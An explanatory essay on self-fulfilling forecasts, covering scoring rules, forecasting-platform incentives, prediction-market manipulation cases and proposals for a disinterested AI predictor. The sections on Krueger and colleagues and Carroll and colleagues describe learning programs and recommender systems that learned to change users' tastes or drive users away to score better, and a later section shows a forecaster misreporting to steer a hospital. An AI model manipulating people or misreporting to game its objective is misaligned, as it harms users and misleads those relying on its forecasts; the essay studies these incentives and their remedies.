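With two outcomes, a specially designed rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as anyone likes, but the penalty for the same mistake then varies greatly with the forecast. If the slope is 0.5 and the designer wants to keep the error within one percentage point, the exponential version of such a rule penalizes a small mistake near a forecast of 67% about 4,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that penalties vary in a similar way under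 every rule with this guarantee, and that no proper rule can achieve it with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive in a particular model of binary forecasts.

When several forecasts are self-consistent, the score also favours some over others. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, a newspaper publishes the forecast, and the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the 10% and 90% forecasts and 0.24 for the 60% forecast. The score therefore discourages the 60% forecast but gives the newspaper no reason to prefer a safe bank to one that will probably fail.

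### Making people easier to predict

A program that recommends news articles can predict its users' clicks more accurately by learning their tastes, by changing those tastes, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning program will find the last two methods.

In the simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will have no randomness at the next step. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, this bad prediction adds at least 0.25 to the squared error now and reduces it by 1 at the next step.

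Programs trained in the ordinary way predicted zero for both, because the training adjusted each prediction only to reduce its own error. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned the bad prediction, because copies that had made their own surroundings more predictable scored better on the same measure of accuracy and so survived.

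The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic and users left if they disliked what they saw. Population-based training sped up both the gains in accuracy and the changes in users' interests and the mix of users. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only among programs that were right more than 60% of the time, apparently because weaker programs could not raise their accuracy by influencing users.

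Krueger and colleagues moved the programs between copies of the environment, so that none stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the simulated news service. They had built the users' reactions into the simulation, so the experiment shows what a training method can exploit but doesn't show what real news services do. In 2022 Micah Carroll and colleagues found, also in simulation, that recommendation systems trained to keep users engaged over long periods learned to shift users' preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy.

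### Choosing questions and copying the crowd

Forecasters who cannot make events more predictable can still improve their average score by choosing predictable questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines websites where people compete to forecast public events. If a website ranks people by their average Brier score, someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. A perfect forecast of 30%, for example, has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which would make their average worse. This ranking therefore discourages forecasts on uncertain questions, which are often the ones people most need help with.

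Other websites compare each forecaster with the crowd and add up the results. This rewards answering every question, even by copying others. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 60%, and a third copies their average, 40%. If the event happens, the first two receive penalties of 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.40, and the copier receives 0.36. If it doesn't happen, the first two average 0.20 and the copier receives 0.16. Either way, the copier beats their average by 0.04 without knowing anything about the subject. Lawsen or a coauthor was among the 50 highest-ranked forecasters on the website Metaculus, and their paper estimates that pure copying could put a new user in the top 100 within months.

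Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Nine of the ten top forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. When only the top places win prizes, a forecaster may do better by gambling than by reporting honestly. In a simulated tournament with five questions and about 30 rivals, a forecaster who knew the true distributions finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by reporting them honestly, and 17.3% of the time by misstating its uncertainty on two questions.

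Sempere and Lawsen found the largest incentive to lie in the score used by Good Judgment Open, another forecasting website. It averaged a forecaster's daily penalties over the time the question was open, so early forecasts counted for much more if the question closed early. Suppose that an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and that otherwise the question stays open for a year. The first two weeks make up the whole record if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if not. The expected penalty for an early forecast p is

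0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest at p = 0.74. A forecaster who believed 10% would therefore get the best expected score by saying 74%. Unlike the earlier problems with influence, this one has a simple cure, which is to use a proper rule.

### Betting on an outcome one can change

Prediction markets reward accuracy with money. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. Anyone who can make the event happen can profit by buying the contract while its price is low and then causing the event.

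On 30 October 2025, people were betting on which words speakers would use in an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Near the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the betting market, then added the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, Blockchain, Staking and Web3" (Coinbase, *Q3 25 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). About $84,000 was at stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025).

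In February 2026 the former US congressman George Santos traded contracts on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union* reports the findings of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such contracts. Santos bought "yes" contracts, asked his followers which suit he should wear, and sold after the price rose. He later posted a video insisting he would attend, and began buying "no" contracts about 40 minutes afterwards. On the day of the address, he wrote that he was watching from an airport.

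Santos settled in July, giving up about $17,500 in profits and paying a penalty of the same size. His lawyer said that this was not an admission of wrongdoing (Mondaq, *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case*). The case was the CFTC's first over alleged manipulation in a prediction market. The National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains that insider trading law in these markets covers people who misuse someone else's information. It did not apply to Santos because his plans were his own. In September the CFTC warned that contracts on what a person will say or attend carry a heightened risk of manipulation (Keely, 2026, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*).

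Someone can also win such a bet by changing the measurement. In April 2026 the temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, which the prediction market Polymarket used to settle bets on Paris weather, showed two sudden evening spikes. On 15 April the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*. The national weather service suspected tampering and complained to the police, but nobody had confirmed the cause at the time. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim (2026) report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that one user won $14,000 on the first spike and another won $20,000 on the second.

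The best statistical evidence comes from bets on Bitcoin. In February 2026, Polymarket introduced a contract that paid $1 if Bitcoin's price was higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that after the launch, net buying or selling of Bitcoin on Binance, the largest exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was 3.9 times as large when the bet was close to even, which is when a small price change is most likely to decide the outcome. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if traders were pushing the price without any real news.

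Dai and colleagues classed the 10% of windows with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated. In ordinary windows, a side that the market gave a 90–100% chance of winning just before the close lost 1% of the time. In manipulated windows where a late push went against such a side, it lost 34% of the time. They also identified 821 accounts as likely manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the others.

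Some of this follows from how the windows and accounts were chosen. Heavy last-second selling will sometimes reverse the outcome of a bet whatever the seller's motive, and accounts chosen for their profits will show profits. A rule change in August provides a better test. Polymarket began using the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds could move the result only a sixth as much. The unusual trading largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed who won. Before the change, these accounts would have looked like excellent forecasters to anyone who saw only their winning bets.

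### Predicting one's own acts

Armstrong could have forecast his closing words on the earnings call with near certainty because he could decide what to say and then say it. An accurate forecast would not have shown that he understood earnings calls.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explored this kind of knowledge in *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical at the end. But the shopper's list is a guide to what he should buy, so if butter is on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the list. The detective's list is a record of what the man bought, so if the detective wrote down butter instead of margarine, the mistake is in the list.

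David Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) treats an intention as a kind of self-fulfilling prediction. On this view, someone deciding between tea and coffee can correctly predict either without first having evidence about which one they will drink, because they will act on the prediction they settle on. Anscombe distinguished intentions from predictions more sharply, but both accounts explain why people can be right about their own acts without having studied themselves.

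Predicting your own actions correctly requires some knowledge of what you can do. Many people who announce that they will give up smoking are wrong. But when the act is easy, a correct prediction may show only that the person decided to do it. A householder who forecasts an indoor temperature of 20°C can make the forecast come true by setting the thermostat, while a visitor who predicts the temperature from the weather and the thickness of the walls relies on knowing how they affect it.

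### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Beliefs can also affect an outcome without anyone deciding on it. Hilary Greaves examined such cases in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). In Promotion, Alice's insecure boss prefers employees who lack confidence, so if she believes to degree x that he will promote her, her chance of promotion is 1 − x. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm and confidence helps him, so if he believes to degree x that he will succeed, his chance of success is x.

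Should a rational person hold the most accurate belief they could bring about, or the one that fits the evidence? In Promotion, x = 0.5 is both. It is the only degree of belief that matches the chance it produces, and it has the lowest expected Brier penalty. In Leap, every degree of belief matches the chance it produces, so the evidence does not favour any of them. The expected penalty is x(1 − x), which is zero at 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5. Someone concerned only with accuracy would tell Bob to be certain, with no preference between certainty of success and certainty of falling.

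Greaves uses another case to separate the two standards completely. Emily can see a child in front of her. Ten other children are in a summerhouse, and each will come out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that the child in front of her is there. If she is certain of this, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and her expected penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that no child is in front of her, her total penalty is only 1, for that false belief, because she can be certain, and right, that the other ten will come out.

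The case for accuracy is that people normally follow the evidence because it leads them to the truth, so it seems odd to insist on it when another belief would make them more accurate overall. The opposing view is that Emily has no reason to think the child isn't there, only a reason to want to think so, as she would if someone offered her money for it. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein have argued that beliefs should fit the world, and that a belief gets no credit for changing the world to fit other beliefs. Greaves concluded that a version of causal decision theory handles most of her puzzles, but that no theory based on maximising accuracy seems to give the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's.

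People who rely on forecasts have a practical reason to prefer the evidential standard. In the example at the start of this section, a forecast of 0 has the best expected score but misleads anyone who uses it to prepare for the event. The forecaster can also publish 0 while privately believing 20%, but it is hard to see how someone could sincerely believe an event is impossible while knowing it has a 20% chance. The evidential standard still gives no guidance to Bob, or to a newspaper that can choose among several self-consistent forecasts of a bank run.

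### Forecasts for each possible action

One remedy is to forecast what would happen under each possible response. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a simplified epidemic in which the government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be right. But a forecaster can correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it. The government can then choose distancing without making either statement false.

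This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision. Once that decision is fixed, changing the forecast makes no further difference:

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A)

Here F is the forecast, A the action and Y the outcome. The condition holds if F can affect Y only through A, and A and Y have no common cause that the forecast leaves out. Boeken and colleagues proved that, when one knows only the causal graph, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the graph guarantees this equation. Conditional forecasting would not help Bob, because his confidence affects his chance of success even after he has decided to jump.

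Correct conditional forecasts may not earn the best score when they influence which action is taken. Suppose treatment A succeeds 60% of the time and treatment B only 10%, and a hospital uses whichever treatment has the higher forecast and scores only that forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected Brier penalty of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecaster who reports 5% for A and 10% for B makes the hospital choose B and has an expected penalty of only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false forecast for A goes undetected because no patient receives A.

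Decision markets have this weakness too. In these markets, people bet on the outcome of each possible action, and the organiser cancels the bets on actions nobody takes. Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision maker choose partly at random and give more weight to the results of unlikely choices. The hospital could use the treatment with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, then divide the penalty for the treatment it used by the probability of choosing that treatment. The probabilities cancel, so the expected total is the sum of the expected penalties for A and B, regardless of which has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts now have an expected penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, and the lie about A raises it to 0.63.

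However, the hospital must sometimes use a treatment that it expects to be worse, which lowers its success rate from 60% to 55%. It could use the worse treatment only 1% of the time, but it would then have to multiply those penalties by 100, so a forecaster's pay would depend heavily on a few rare cases. The hospital must also follow the random choice, which may be hard to justify to the patient.

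The hospital could instead pay the forecaster partly for successful treatments. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a suitably scaled proper score to such a payment can reward both honesty and good decisions. In the example, if the payment is 1 for each success minus the Brier penalty, an honest forecaster earns 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 on average, while one who steers the hospital to B earns 0.01. However, with an honest forecaster no patient would receive B, so the forecast for B would remain untested.

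Their other solution is to penalise only the error term, (f − g(f))², and ignore how unpredictable the event is. Estimating this term requires more than one outcome. If the same forecast produces two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂, each 0 or 1, the product (f − y₁)(f − y₂) equals the error term on average. In the example at the start of this section, the expected penalty is 0.04 for a forecast of 0 and zero for the honest forecast of 0.4. This could work when a model makes the same forecast for many similar people, but not when it forecasts a single election.

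### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

The remaining approach is to build a forecaster that gains nothing from influencing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that repeated retraining produces such a forecaster. Each update treats the latest outcomes as given, so the forecaster does not select the self-consistent forecast with the best score.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version. An AI system would be trained on a fixed collection of statements to estimate how probable other statements are, given that evidence. The effects of releasing its predictions would never influence its training. The system could still predict that an announcement would cause a bank run, but its training would not have rewarded it for causing or preventing one.

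The training data would also distinguish facts from claims. The system would treat most text as a record of what somebody said, so that it would learn to explain people's goals and lies without adopting them. A separate safeguard would withhold answers that seemed too likely to cause harm.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They reason that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, that few possible predictors make such errors, and that the training would not directly reward them. They describe what the system for sorting facts from claims must achieve but do not supply one. Their result does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or the misuse of accurate predictions.

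The rule against rewarding predictors for the consequences of their forecasts also has to cover how developers choose between predictors. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, each program learned only to reduce its current error, but the incentive to change the world returned when an outer process kept the programs with the best results. A company could restore the same incentive by releasing several disinterested predictors and keeping the one whose public forecasts scored best. Bengio and colleagues therefore also rule out using deployment results to choose future predictors.
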